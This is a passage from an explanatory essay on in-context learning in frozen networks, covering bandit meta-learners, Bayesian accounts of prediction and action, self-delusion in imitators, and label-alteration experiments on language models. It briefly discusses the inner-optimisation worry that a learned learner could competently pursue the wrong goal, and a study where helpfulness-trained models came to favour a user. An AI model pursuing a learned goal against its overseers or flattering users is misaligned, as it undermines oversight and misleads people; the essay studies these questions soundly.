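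Next, suppose that the longer it has rained, the more likely rain becomes. After $k$ rainy days in a row, the chance of another is

$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

which gives 0.67 after one day, 0.75 after two and 0.9 after eight. A forecaster that has picked up this pattern in base training will do better and better on a rainy spell, with its weights frozen, as it sees more examples of rain. It has only to count the days.

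An ideal bandit player uses the same formula for an arm that has paid every time. So as long as the rain lasts, a forecaster who knows a fixed fact about the weather makes exactly the same predictions as a learner who began with no idea how rainy the place was and has been finding out. Their predictions differ after the first sunny day. After eight days of rain and one of sun, the forecaster restarts its count and gives rain a chance of 0.5, while the learner still counts the eight wet days and gives $9/11$, or 0.82. People had mostly seen GPT-3's score rise on one kind of example, which would not distinguish the forecaster from the learner.

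In the last stage, the rules of the weather change over time. First rainy and sunny days alternate, then each day is independent of the last, then long spells become more likely to end, and then the weather repeats a pattern such as rain, rain, sun. To forecast well, the model has to work out from recent days which rule applies. Although this begins to look like a general-purpose learner, Demski points out that it may still be just a good model of the weather, with no second model inside it, and that an agent may likewise have a good model of its task without anything that resembles a new reinforcement-learning algorithm.

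Demski adds that, at some level of complexity, training may find one general way of adapting more easily than every specific pattern. For example, there are over a million possible 20-day sequences of sunny and rainy days, and any of them might repeat. Storing them all would be impractical, but the rule "forecast whatever the weather was 20 days ago" covers every one, and the rule "find the last time recent days looked like this, and forecast what came next" also covers other lengths. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on inner optimisation, later said that if Anthropic's findings about transformers are right, in-context learning relies on a fairly simple mechanism of about this kind, which he compared to a standard method that looks up the most similar earlier cases.

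General adaptation isn't necessarily inner optimisation, though Demski thought it might count. The look-up rule can pick up a pattern nobody has seen before, yet it fails Hubinger and colleagues' test because it compares no options and has no objective. A different forecaster might score several possible pattern lengths by how well each fits the past month, and use the best. That would be search, with a standard of its own. But it would be searching for a good description of the weather, so a plan to change the weather would be of no use to it.

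All of this applies to both GPT-3 and the agents, so it is no reason to treat them differently. If good modelling is enough to explain GPT-3's improvement, it is also enough to explain that of a bandit player that keeps two counts per arm.

### Locating arithmetic

The remaining reason is that GPT-3 may only be recognising which of its existing skills the prompt calls for, rather than learning. Demski calls this task location and credits the idea to nostalgebraist's *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020). In Demski's summary, GPT-3 probably doesn't learn arithmetic from the examples, but does learn that the current task is arithmetic.

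Nostalgebraist's original argument is more careful than that and is mostly a criticism of the experiment. Nostalgebraist granted that GPT-3 had no memorised table of sums, which left two possibilities. One was that GPT-3 had worked out real arithmetic from the numbers in its training text. In that case, examples in the prompt should hardly matter, because a model that can only do ordinary addition gains little from being shown that the plus sign has its ordinary meaning. The other was that GPT-3 had a general ability to reason with arbitrary formal systems, including fake arithmetics in which the symbols mean something else. Then the examples would matter a lot, since they would show which system was in use. But that ability would be astonishing in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had it.

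According to nostalgebraist's best guess, Brown and colleagues had in mind the difference between knowing how to do a task and knowing that it is the task at hand. If so, arithmetic was a poor choice of task. Their prompts contained 50 solved problems, and it is hard to see how the fiftieth would help identify the task after the first 49, unless the model still gave weight to a rule that matches ordinary addition 98 per cent of the time.

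So the arithmetic results can't show whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or only locates old ones. Other results in the same paper support different answers. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, scores rose with the first example and then stayed nearly flat, as we would expect if GPT-3 were only locating a task it already knew. But on the puzzle with random symbols between letters, it kept improving well beyond the first example. If it only needed to identify the puzzle, most of those examples should have been unnecessary.

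Nostalgebraist was most impressed by a result that the GPT-3 paper barely discussed. The researchers told the model that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". The paper reports six attempts of this kind, all successful. That is a very small sample, but the link between the word and jumping has to come from the prompt, because the researchers made the word up. GPT-3 had surely learned how dictionary definitions work during training. It located that skill and used it to learn a new fact, so location and learning can both happen even within a single sentence.

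Demski gave the similar example of Harry Potter parodies. A model that writes one after a minimal demonstration draws on an enormous amount of prior knowledge, and it could not do the same in an alien language with its weights frozen. Yet the task is new, and the model does it well. Later experiments on task recognition tried to separate the use of prior knowledge from the learning of a new task.

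In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it and said that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion. If so, the confusion extends to the agents, because a bandit player that only has to work out which game from a familiar family it is playing also locates a task rather than learning one, by the standard applied to GPT-3. Demski did ask whether the agents were true learners or only had a good model, and answered, "I have no idea."

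### Warm water and hot water

Demski leaned towards thinking that there is a meaningful distinction, with very fuzzy edges, between a system that has learned a general-purpose learning algorithm and one that has "merely" learned a very good conditional model. Only the first would count as a mesa-learner. One commenter doubted that there is a boundary, suggesting that the two kinds of system differ only in degree. The commenter argued that human reasoning could also be described as a very good conditional model, and that people may not be such general learners anyway if neural networks can quickly overtake them on subjects like DNA.

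Replying to Shah, Demski also described a spectrum, from "just learning the task", as when the Pong player looks at the ball, to "learning to learn". Shah found this reasonable and couldn't see how else one would think about it. By then the disagreement was small. Everyone accepted a continuum, and Demski mainly insisted that a system's position on it matters. If GPT-3 only locates tasks, its training data tightly constrain what it will do, but if it learns on the fly, it is less constrained and has more room to pursue the wrong goal competently.

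The spectrum view seems right about the mathematics. Any frozen network is a conditional model, and a perfect universal learner would be one too, so being a conditional model doesn't rule out being a learner. Networks differ by degree in how many kinds of regularity they can pick up from a history. But this isn't enough to support Demski's inference about safety, because a network could pick up almost any regularity and use it only to predict.

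Demski also expected systems to keep moving towards the general end as they grew. Another commenter's remarks suggest that this depends on what they train on. The commenter said that an inner learner can beat the outer algorithm that produced it because it is more specialised, and gave the example of Dactyl, a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a cube. The outer algorithm produced a recurrent network that can adapt to many slightly different hands from very little experience, probably several orders of magnitude faster than the outer algorithm could directly. But the network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, which the outer algorithm can also learn to play.

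If a wider range of training tasks produces a more general inner learner, then GPT-3 was more likely than the bandit agents to have a general way of learning from context, contrary to the usual reading in 2020. The bandit agents trained on one narrow family of games, while GPT-3 trained on text about nearly everything, in which each document has its own subject, vocabulary and conventions to pick up. This difference alone doesn't show whether GPT-3 has a goal.

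### Doing without the word

Mikulik proposed that people stop using the word "learning" for what frozen networks do, or reserve it for its usual technical sense of changing the weights through optimisation. Mikulik accepted that a policy's responses to its observations could become very sophisticated, perhaps with interesting internal structure, but thought they need not resemble either a reinforcement-learning agent's learning process or learning in the everyday sense.

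This came out of an argument with Hubinger over why networks come to adapt through their activations at all. Hubinger argued that the outer algorithm gets new information only after the network has acted, so the network has to do any computation that acting well requires. Mikulik replied that a programmer can have the weights updated after every observation, and that training on a range of bandits would probably still produce a network that adapts through its activations. Mikulik thought a better explanation was that gradient descent is a clumsy way to track facts about the current episode. It moves the weights in small local steps, and the weights may not be arranged so that such steps lead from one set of bandit statistics to another, whereas a hidden state can jump straight to the new values.

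Mikulik also could not see how anything worth calling learning could happen within a single time step. Hubinger offered language modelling as an example, because to continue a prompt, a model has to work out what the writer is trying to do and then do it. Mikulik conceded this, and imagined giving some future GPT new mathematical definitions and asking it for original proofs. But he saw no obvious reason why a task that requires learning in that sense should also require an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm.

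The advice is sound but limited. Most of the contrast between GPT-3 and the bandit agents disappears when we replace "it learns" with "its outputs depend on the history in such-and-such a way", because much of the contrast came from the vivid associations of the word "learns". However, the new wording applies equally well to the Pong player and the author of original proofs, and Demski wanted to talk about the difference between those two.

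The word "optimisation" has caused the same trouble. Mikulik became increasingly convinced that it was a mistake to call the central idea of the 2019 paper "mesa-optimisation", and would now prefer something like "learned goal-directedness". Demski argues in a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimiser does not require explicit search. But Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso, in a 2026 talk about a network they present as a mesa-optimiser, still define optimisation as considering many plans and picking the best. Mikulik's term would at least have made it clearer that the 2020 evidence was about performance, not goals.

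## How far does one mathematical account cover prediction and action?

A year before the dispute over the bandit agents, a DeepMind group that included several of the agents' creators asked what a frozen network with memory computes if its training has fully succeeded. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) answers the question first for prediction, then builds its account of action on that answer. The prediction part is old Bayesian statistics, and a network can learn it without being programmed to.

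### Why a good forecaster has to update

Suppose a network is trained to predict coin flips. Each training sequence consists of repeated flips of one coin, drawn from a large bag of coins with different biases. The network predicts every flip and is trained with log-loss, but its input never identifies the coin.

Consider one particular history $h$, such as "heads, heads, tails". It turns up many times in training, from many different coins. Each time, the network has to give the same probabilities $\pi(x \mid h)$ for the next flip $x$, because it has only the history to go on. If $x$ follows $h$ in a fraction $P(x \mid h)$ of cases, the average loss after this history is

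$$-\sum_x P(x \mid h)\,\log \pi(x \mid h)$$

This is lowest when $\pi(x \mid h) = P(x \mid h)$. Any other forecast costs an extra $\sum_x P(x \mid h) \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{\pi(x \mid h)}$, which is never negative. So the ideal network reports how often each outcome follows the history, pooled over all the coins. Splitting that frequency up by coin, or more generally by task $z$, gives

$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,P(x \mid z, h)$$

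This is the Bayesian mixture, which weights each possible task's forecast by the probability of that task given the history.

The frequencies in the training data follow Bayes' rule. If half the coins land heads three times in four and the other half one time in four, then three quarters of the sequences that begin with heads come from the first kind of coin. After one head, the probability of another is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$, up from 0.5 before the flip. A network that simply fits the frequencies in its training sequences will predict heads with that probability.

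If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally common, the sum becomes an integral. After three heads and one tail, a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ has a weight proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, so the forecast of another head is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^3(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{2}{3}$$

For $n_H$ heads in $n$ flips, the same calculation gives $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$, the rule that an ideal bandit player applies to an arm. The order of the flips makes no difference, so the 16 possible histories of four flips reduce to five pairs of counts. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it keeps everything in the history that helps with the forecast. The frozen network's apparent learning consists of updating this summary in memory, for example by adding one to the heads count when a flip lands heads, which requires no objective or comparison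 of options.

An agent that bets on the same coin and wins 1 for each correct call needs the same counts as the predictor. After three heads and one tail, it should bet on heads, which wins with probability 2/3. If it instead bet at random, choosing heads with the forecast probability of 2/3 and tails with 1/3, it would win with probability $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$. The predictor and the agent can share a memory and differ only in the read-out, the last step from memory to output.

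The argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent the mixture, its memory has room for the summary, and training reaches the minimum. Even then, the result implies little about histories that rarely came up in training.

A base model trains on this same loss, so the argument applies to it too. Its $z$ is whatever shaped a document and becomes clear only gradually from the text, such as the author's opinions or the rule of a word puzzle. Nobody sorted GPT-3's training text into tasks, but Ortega, Wang and colleagues argue that meta-learning does not require this. In their argument, a network with a finite number of memory states reads an endless stream from a single source, so it must keep returning to at least one of those states. Each return can count as the start of a new episode, whose task is the hidden condition of the source at that moment. They call this spontaneous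 meta-learning and warn that designers cannot easily control what a network learns this way.

### How close real networks come

Two months after the 2020 dispute, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on trained networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used ten forecasting tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough to calculate the ideal Bayesian solution. They trained ten recurrent networks for each task, using log-loss for forecasting and reward for the bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

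The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal solutions on both kinds of task. Networks from different training runs behaved differently at first but came to behave the same way. In the plotted episodes, the match also continued to step 30, which is longer than any training episode.

To compare the internal states of a network and the ideal solution, the researchers gave both the same history and trained a small translator to map one's memory to the other's. They then checked whether the receiving system still produced the right output when it started from the translated memory. Translating from the network to the ideal solution worked very well, but in the other direction the outputs were sometimes wrong, probably because the networks store more information than they need. For example, the ideal forecaster has the same counts after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads,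 but a trained network may be in a different state after each, and no translator can map the single ideal state to both. Log-loss doesn't penalise this extra information because it scores only the forecasts.

In the bandit tasks, a translator could map even untrained networks' memories well onto the ideal counts, probably because a large random recurrent network puts almost every history into its own state, which lets the translator recover whatever it needs. Finding the right counts in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that training put them there, and the network's outputs are a better guide.

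The study also included networks without recurrence, which saw only a window of recent steps. With a window as long as the whole episode, they performed almost as well as the recurrent networks on some tasks but worse on others. This partly supports the view that a network can rebuild from the text what a recurrent one would carry forward, though these were plain feedforward networks, not transformers.

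Large language models fit the theory less closely. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave openly available models prompts about coin flips and measured the probability each model assigned to heads. Without example flips, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in words had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Example flips had far more effect. Three moved the models a good deal closer to the true bias, though even 100 didn't bring them all the way to it.

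In another test, the coin landed heads 75 per cent of the time for 50 flips and 25 per cent for the next 50. The models' forecasts followed a Bayesian count that gives older flips less weight. At each step, the running counts of heads and tails are multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, then the new flip adds one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all the flips together never carry more weight than ten new ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the models' poor starting points, not to their updating.

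A forecaster that gives old flips less weight may still be Bayesian, if its training data suggest that coins can change. This flexibility is also a weakness of the theory, because someone who is free to choose the tasks and how common each one is can describe almost any consistent forecaster as a Bayesian mixture. The theory makes sharp predictions only when researchers know the training tasks, as they did in the 2020 experiments but do not for a model trained on the web.

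*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used the same coin and compared the models' forecasts with the formula $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$. It tested seven models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on 100 flips shown one at a time. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but those of small models often moved too little and those of large models often moved too far, towards 0 or 1. In another task, the models were given a person's ratings of 50 films and had to infer which of four types of viewer the person was and predict how they would rate one more film. Larger models identified the type better but did not reliably predict the rating better. So even in pure prediction, a model can infer the hidden fact and then fail to use it well. All seven models had been further trained to follow instructions, which may have distorted forecasts that were right after base training.

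### Paying to find out

Betting on a coin fits the account easily because the bettor sees every flip. A bandit player sees only the payouts of the arms it pulls, so it also has to choose which arms to learn about.

Suppose a safe arm pays 0.5 on every pull. A second arm either pays 1 every time, with probability 0.4, or never pays anything. A good forecaster expects 0.5 from a pull of the safe arm and 0.4 from a pull of the other. An agent that always takes the arm with the higher forecast will pull the safe arm ten times, collect 5, and never discover what the second arm does. If it tries the second arm first, it collects 10 with probability 0.4. Otherwise it gets nothing from the first pull and 4.5 from nine pulls of the safe arm:

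$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 6.7$$

Trying the uncertain arm on the first pull lowers that pull's expected payout by 0.1, but the information gained raises the expected payout of the next nine pulls by 1.8 in total. On the last pull, information has no value, so the safe arm is better. With two pulls left, trying the uncertain arm is already better, with an expected total payout of 1.1 against 1.0 for the safe arm.

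So a read-out that picks the highest forecast, which was perfect for the coin, is not good enough here. The agent has to take account of how many pulls remain and how its own forecasts will change. If $b$ is the summary of the history and $n$ the number of pulls left, the most an agent can expect to earn is

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \sum_r P(r \mid a, b)\,\big[\,r + V_{n-1}(b')\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the payout of arm $a$ and $b'$ is the summary after the agent has seen it. A good predictor could supply every probability in this formula. The additions are the payouts themselves and the maximum, which comes up again at every future pull. A text predictor's loss in base training contains neither.

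The formula compares options by an objective, so it resembles the search that defines an inner optimiser. But a fixed rule can be enough to make the same choices. In the 2016 game with an informative arm, the rule is "try the second arm once if at least two pulls remain, and stay with it if it gives a reward". The ideal bandit player in the 2020 experiments was similar. Evaluating the formula directly takes too much computation, so Mikulik and colleagues calculated Gittins indices in advance and had the player look them up. "Bayes-optimal" describes how good the choices are, and this player doesn't look ahead during play, so a network's matching it is no evidence of search.

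The formula also counts only average payouts, so its ideal player is indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that people are not like this, and shows that changes to the training procedure can make agents sensitive to risk and to whether they know little about their situation. Training on reward also determines an agent's attitude to risk, which the forecasts do not specify.

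An agent can also explore without being trained on reward. In Thompson sampling, another method from the 2019 report, a network learns to predict what an expert who knows the hidden task would do, then acts by sampling from that prediction. In the example, the expert would pull the second arm whenever it pays. The network therefore pulls it with probability 0.4 at each step until it has tried that arm once, after which it knows which arm is better. Over ten pulls it earns about 6.4 on average, most of the way from 5 to 6.7, although it assigns no value to information. It earns this much only if it handles its own earlier choices correctly, which an ordinary predictor does not do.

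### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the problem with a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand. It learns to predict the expert faultlessly, giving each box a probability of 1/2 and then, once the expert has chosen a box, predicting a prize with certainty.

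If the predictor now chooses a box by sampling from its own forecast and picks box 1, its history looks just like the expert's records, so it again predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is 1/2, because a random pick is not evidence of where the prize is. The error of treating one's own action as evidence about the hidden state of the world is called self-delusion.

In the study of causation, setting something oneself is an intervention, as opposed to an observation. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the example of a lawn sprinkler. If its use depends on the season, then a farmer who sees it running learns something about the time of year, but a farmer who switches it on does not. The notation $do(a)$ marks an action as an intervention. Let $z$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the choice of box and $o$ what the box turns out to contain.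 Someone who watches the expert should update by

$$P(z \mid a, o) = \frac{P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(o \mid z, a)}{\sum_{z'} P(z')\,P(a \mid z')\,P(o \mid z', a)}$$

and someone who made the choice without knowing $z$ should update by

$$P(z \mid do(a), o) = \frac{P(z)\,P(o \mid z, a)}{\sum_{z'} P(z')\,P(o \mid z', a)}$$

The second formula lacks the factor $P(a \mid z)$, the probability that the expert makes this choice if the prize is at $z$. Before the box is opened, $o$ drops out of both formulas. If the choice is box 1, the observer's formula then gives a probability of $\frac{1/2 \times 1}{1/2 \times 1 + 1/2 \times 0} = 1$ that the prize is there, and the chooser's gives 1/2. If box 1 turns out to contain a frog, the chooser's formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The observer's formula gives 0/0 because the expert never opened a box with a frog in it, so a predictor has had no relevant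 training for this case.

The same error would make the Thompson sampler do worse in the example with the safe arm. With probability 0.6 it pulls the safe arm first. The expert would do that only if the second arm never paid, so a deluded imitator infers from its own pull that the second arm is worthless and never tries it. Its average over ten pulls is at most $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 6.7$, or about 5.7.

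Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues also simulated a less extreme case with five arms. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The imperfect expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The researchers ran two versions of the imitator three times each, with 20 pulls per run. The version that treated its own pulls as observations settled on the wrong arm in two of its three runs. The version that treated them as interventions explored for longer and found the best arm every time.

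Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains the result. If the imitator pulls arm 3 and counts this as the expert's choice, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A missed payout should then lower them by a factor of $0.75/0.25 = 3$. Pulling an arm and getting nothing therefore doubles the imitator's odds that the arm is the best, so the imitator is almost certain to get stuck.

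A text predictor is in the same position whenever it continues text by people who knew things that the text doesn't mention. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to say who wrote a research paper without having that information, and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of its input. In the training text, a statement like that usually came from somebody who had checked, so the model continues as if Maxwell really were the author. The mistake matters less if the rest of the input soon reveals the hidden facts, because the model's own choices then add little and both formulas give nearly the same answer.

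### What a different training signal changes

The two formulas differ only in the factor $P(a \mid z)$, which depends on who produced the actions in the training data. Self-delusion is therefore not proof that predictors and agents are different in kind.

If the training sequences contain the network's own choices, the probability that it chooses $a$ depends only on the history, because the network doesn't see $z$. This probability is therefore the same for every $z$ and cancels from the numerator and denominator, which turns the observer's formula into the chooser's. A network trained this way can treat everything in its history as ordinary evidence and still be right.

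The reward-trained bandit agents learned from their own pulls, so they didn't need to be told which parts of the history were their own actions. The network that copied the Gittins method learned from another player's pulls, but that player used only the pulls and payouts that the network also received, so its choices revealed nothing more about the arms. If the network had instead copied a player with a tip about the best arm, it would have learned to treat its own pulls as evidence about which arm was best.

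Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues propose a remedy for imitators, which they call counterfactual teaching. The network forecasts the expert's next action and samples its own action from that forecast. The world responds to the network's action. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The network's forecast is scored against that answer with log-loss, and the answer is left out of the sequence. Forecasts of observations are scored with the usual log-loss against what happened. The researchers prove that a sufficiently flexible network that minimises both losses makes the correct forecasts, which treat its own past actions as interventions. The 2019 report describes training its Thompson sampler in essentially this way.

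The remedy needs an expert who can respond to the network's mistakes, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough. If the network samples an action different from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the sampled action doesn't help, because the hidden facts behind that recording may be different. A larger collection has the same defect, and in 2021 the researchers called this an open problem. Base training on web text has the same limitation, since the writers aren't available to respond to the network's mistakes.

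Douglas and colleagues work around the lack of an expert by retraining the predictor on sequences it has produced, along with their results. This also corrects a second error, in which a predictor predicts that its own future choices will be as bad as those of the players it trained on. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. The predictor trains on players who choose at random. When prompted for a winning player's first move, it gives a diamond a probability of only 1/3, because most random players who start with a diamond later pick a heart and lose. But the predictor itself, if prompted for winning moves, would follow a first diamond with two more every time.

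Retraining removes the error step by step. After a first-round diamond the predictor now always wins, and after a heart it wins half the time, so each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in the class of problems they study, repeated retraining leads in the limit to the best policy and also removes self-delusion. In small transformers trained on simple games, retraining made both errors less common. Douglas and colleagues point out that many of the methods that turn base models into assistants also train a model on its own outputs. If so, the errors should be worst in base models.

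*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* comes close to a direct test of the read-out, because it trains the memory and the read-out separately. A recurrent part learns only to predict the next observation and reward. A feedforward part with no memory of its own receives a compact summary from the recurrent part and learns from reward which action to take. The researchers then repeated the 2020 translation test on a wider range of tasks.

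In one of these, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the wrong door, gains 10 for finding the treasure, and loses 1 each time it listens for an unreliable clue. In the hardest version, the tiger moves and the clues are poor, and only the agents with the separate prediction part came close to the ideal score. In the oracle bandit, a version of the 2016 game with an informative arm, ordinary reward-trained agents fell short because they pulled that arm first but did not use its answer consistently. The agents with the prediction part also had summaries closer to the ideal ones, and letting reward train the recurrent part as well did not bring those summaries any closer.

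In these agents, all the inner learning came from training on prediction, and reward only trained the read-out to use it. The account of forecasting covers a good agent's memory as well as a good predictor's. However, the tasks were small, and the recurrent part learned from the agent's own actions, which a base model does not do. The separation also doesn't show that a read-out is always simple, because in a harder task the best read-out might need to compare future courses of action, and reward would then favour a network that does so.

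### A predictor that reads its own samples

Every time a text predictor writes more than one token, it reads its own output as input. In the ideal case this does no harm on average. After three heads and one tail, the predictor gives heads 2/3. Suppose it now invents the next flip by sampling and adds it to the history. If the invented flip is heads, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. The average is

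$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3}$$

which is where it started. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It means that a predictor can't gain or lose knowledge, on average, by consulting itself.

Within a single run, however, the forecast settles on one particular bias as generated flips accumulate, perhaps 0.5 in one run and 0.8 in the next. Whether this counts as self-delusion depends on what the output is for. It is the right behaviour for writing a plausible record of a coin, since a real record would come from a coin with some definite bias. But if the aim is to learn about an actual coin, the same computation produces certainty from generated flips, which are not evidence about that coin.

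Real language models don't fully meet the ideal, even on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial data whose order, like that of coin flips, carries no information. As the models continued the data with their own samples, their forecasts stayed level on average over short runs but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination", because the model's forecast changes without any new information, and they conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

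The fading counts that Gupta and colleagues found cannot explain the drift, because a predictor that shrinks its old counts and then adds an invented flip still makes the same forecast on average. The test assumes that the model treats order as irrelevant, but a model trained on the web may have learned that sequences in real text tend to change as they go on. Such a model would fail the test but could still be a Bayesian mixture over the kinds of text it trained on. Either way, its forecasts are wrong for data where order really is irrelevant.

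Samanta and colleagues found something similar in conversation. They took Reddit posts about personal conflicts, showed them to models a piece at a time, and asked for a verdict on the poster. Some models only read the pieces, while others also replied to the poster along the way. Both had the same evidence about the conflict, but the models that had replied persistently favoured the poster. This could be self-delusion, in which a model takes its own sympathetic replies as evidence that the poster deserves sympathy. But these models had also been trained to be helpful to users, which could have produced the same bias.

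## Does a text predictor learn a task from its prompt or recognise one it knows?

An ideal predictor gives every possible task a weight and adjusts the weights as it reads, so what it can do with a prompt depends on which tasks count as possible. If base training has left the network with a fixed list of tasks, the prompt can only select from that list, which is task recognition. If the possible tasks include ones that never came up in base training, the same calculation can pick out a new task, which is closer to what people usually mean by learning.

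GPT-3's arithmetic scores couldn't show whether the model was learning the task from its prompt or recognising one it already knew, as nostalgebraist pointed out in 2020. Researchers have since tried to find out by altering the examples in prompts. A typical prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and ends with a review for the model to label. In their pure forms, the two hypotheses predict different results when the examples are altered.

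| Change to the prompt | The model only recognises tasks | The model learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Accuracy hardly falls, because the reviews and the two label words still reveal the task | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Reversed labels | It still calls good reviews positive | It calls good reviews negative |
| A task absent from base training | It fails | It succeeds, given enough examples |
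| Many more examples | Gains stop once the task is clear | Accuracy keeps rising |

### Inference about a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the recognition hypothesis into a mathematical model. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, where a name, a nationality and an occupation tend to appear in that order. To predict the later sentences of a document, a text predictor has to infer its concept from the earlier ones. Given a prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", then names Marie Curie, the predictor can infer the concept in the same way and answer "Polish". Its prediction is a Bayesian mixture, with the hidden concept as the task.

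The hard part of the proof is that prompts don't look like training documents. In a real biography, "German" leads to an occupation and not to another person's name, so each join between examples adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues compare the correct concept $\theta^*$ with a rival $\theta$. After $n$ examples, the prompt has multiplied the rival's relative weight by

$$e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

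If the evidence in each example outweighs the confusion from the joins, $r_n$ settles at a negative number and the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. With $r_n = -0.5$, for instance, ten examples multiply the weight by about 0.007. If this holds for every rival, the model's answers become the best possible as examples accumulate. Longer examples also help, because the inputs are evidence about the concept even without their labels.

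The proof assumes that the correct concept is already in the model's set, so its result is about recognition. Bayes' rule multiplies each concept's weight by how well that concept fits the prompt, so a concept that starts with zero weight stays at zero, however many examples support it. Xie and colleagues also tested this by training small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt, a 16-layer transformer reached about 85 per cent accuracy on one version of the data. In-context learning failed when they gave a four-layer transformer prompts from five concepts that were not in its training data.

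With a wide enough set of concepts, though, the same mathematics describes learning. An ideal predictor trained on coins of every bias can arrive at a bias of 0.731, even if no coin in training had exactly that bias. Calling in-context learning "Bayesian" therefore doesn't settle whether the predictor is learning a task or recognising one. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove a related result and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, but they too study tasks that were part of the training mixture.

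### Random labels

The first large test seemed to favour recognition. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets, though it tested the two largest models on only six of those datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

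Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered the scores of several of the models by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the examples lost their paired format, they helped about as little as having no examples. So the models were using the prompt, but mainly as a guide to what sort of text and answers to expect. Min and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

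This is too strong as a general conclusion, because results varied widely around the averages. One model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. The tasks were also standard ones, such as judging sentiment, which a model can already do well without relying much on 16 examples.

One of the six models had been trained further, on many tasks, to use examples in its prompt. Random labels lowered its score by less than one point. Min and colleagues suspect that the extra training taught it to rely on the easiest cues, such as the format. Training a network on many tasks, as the bandit researchers did, does not guarantee that it will learn more from its input.

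### Reversed labels and meaningless ones

Unlike random labels, reversed labels give a model a rule to learn, and that rule contradicts what it already knows. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a study led by Google researchers, used both reversed labels and labels unrelated to the task. Each prompt had 16 examples per class, and the researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed rule would score below 50 per cent.

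The reversal had little effect on small models. The original GPT-3 models fell to about chance and no lower. But text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model with further training to follow instructions, dropped from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent. A model that reversed all its answers would have scored 9.7 per cent, so this one reversed most of them. Google's PaLM, a base model, went as low as 31 per cent, so the ability to override earlier knowledge does not come only from training to follow instructions. Such training can even weaken that ability, since the versions of PaLM that received it never fell below chance.

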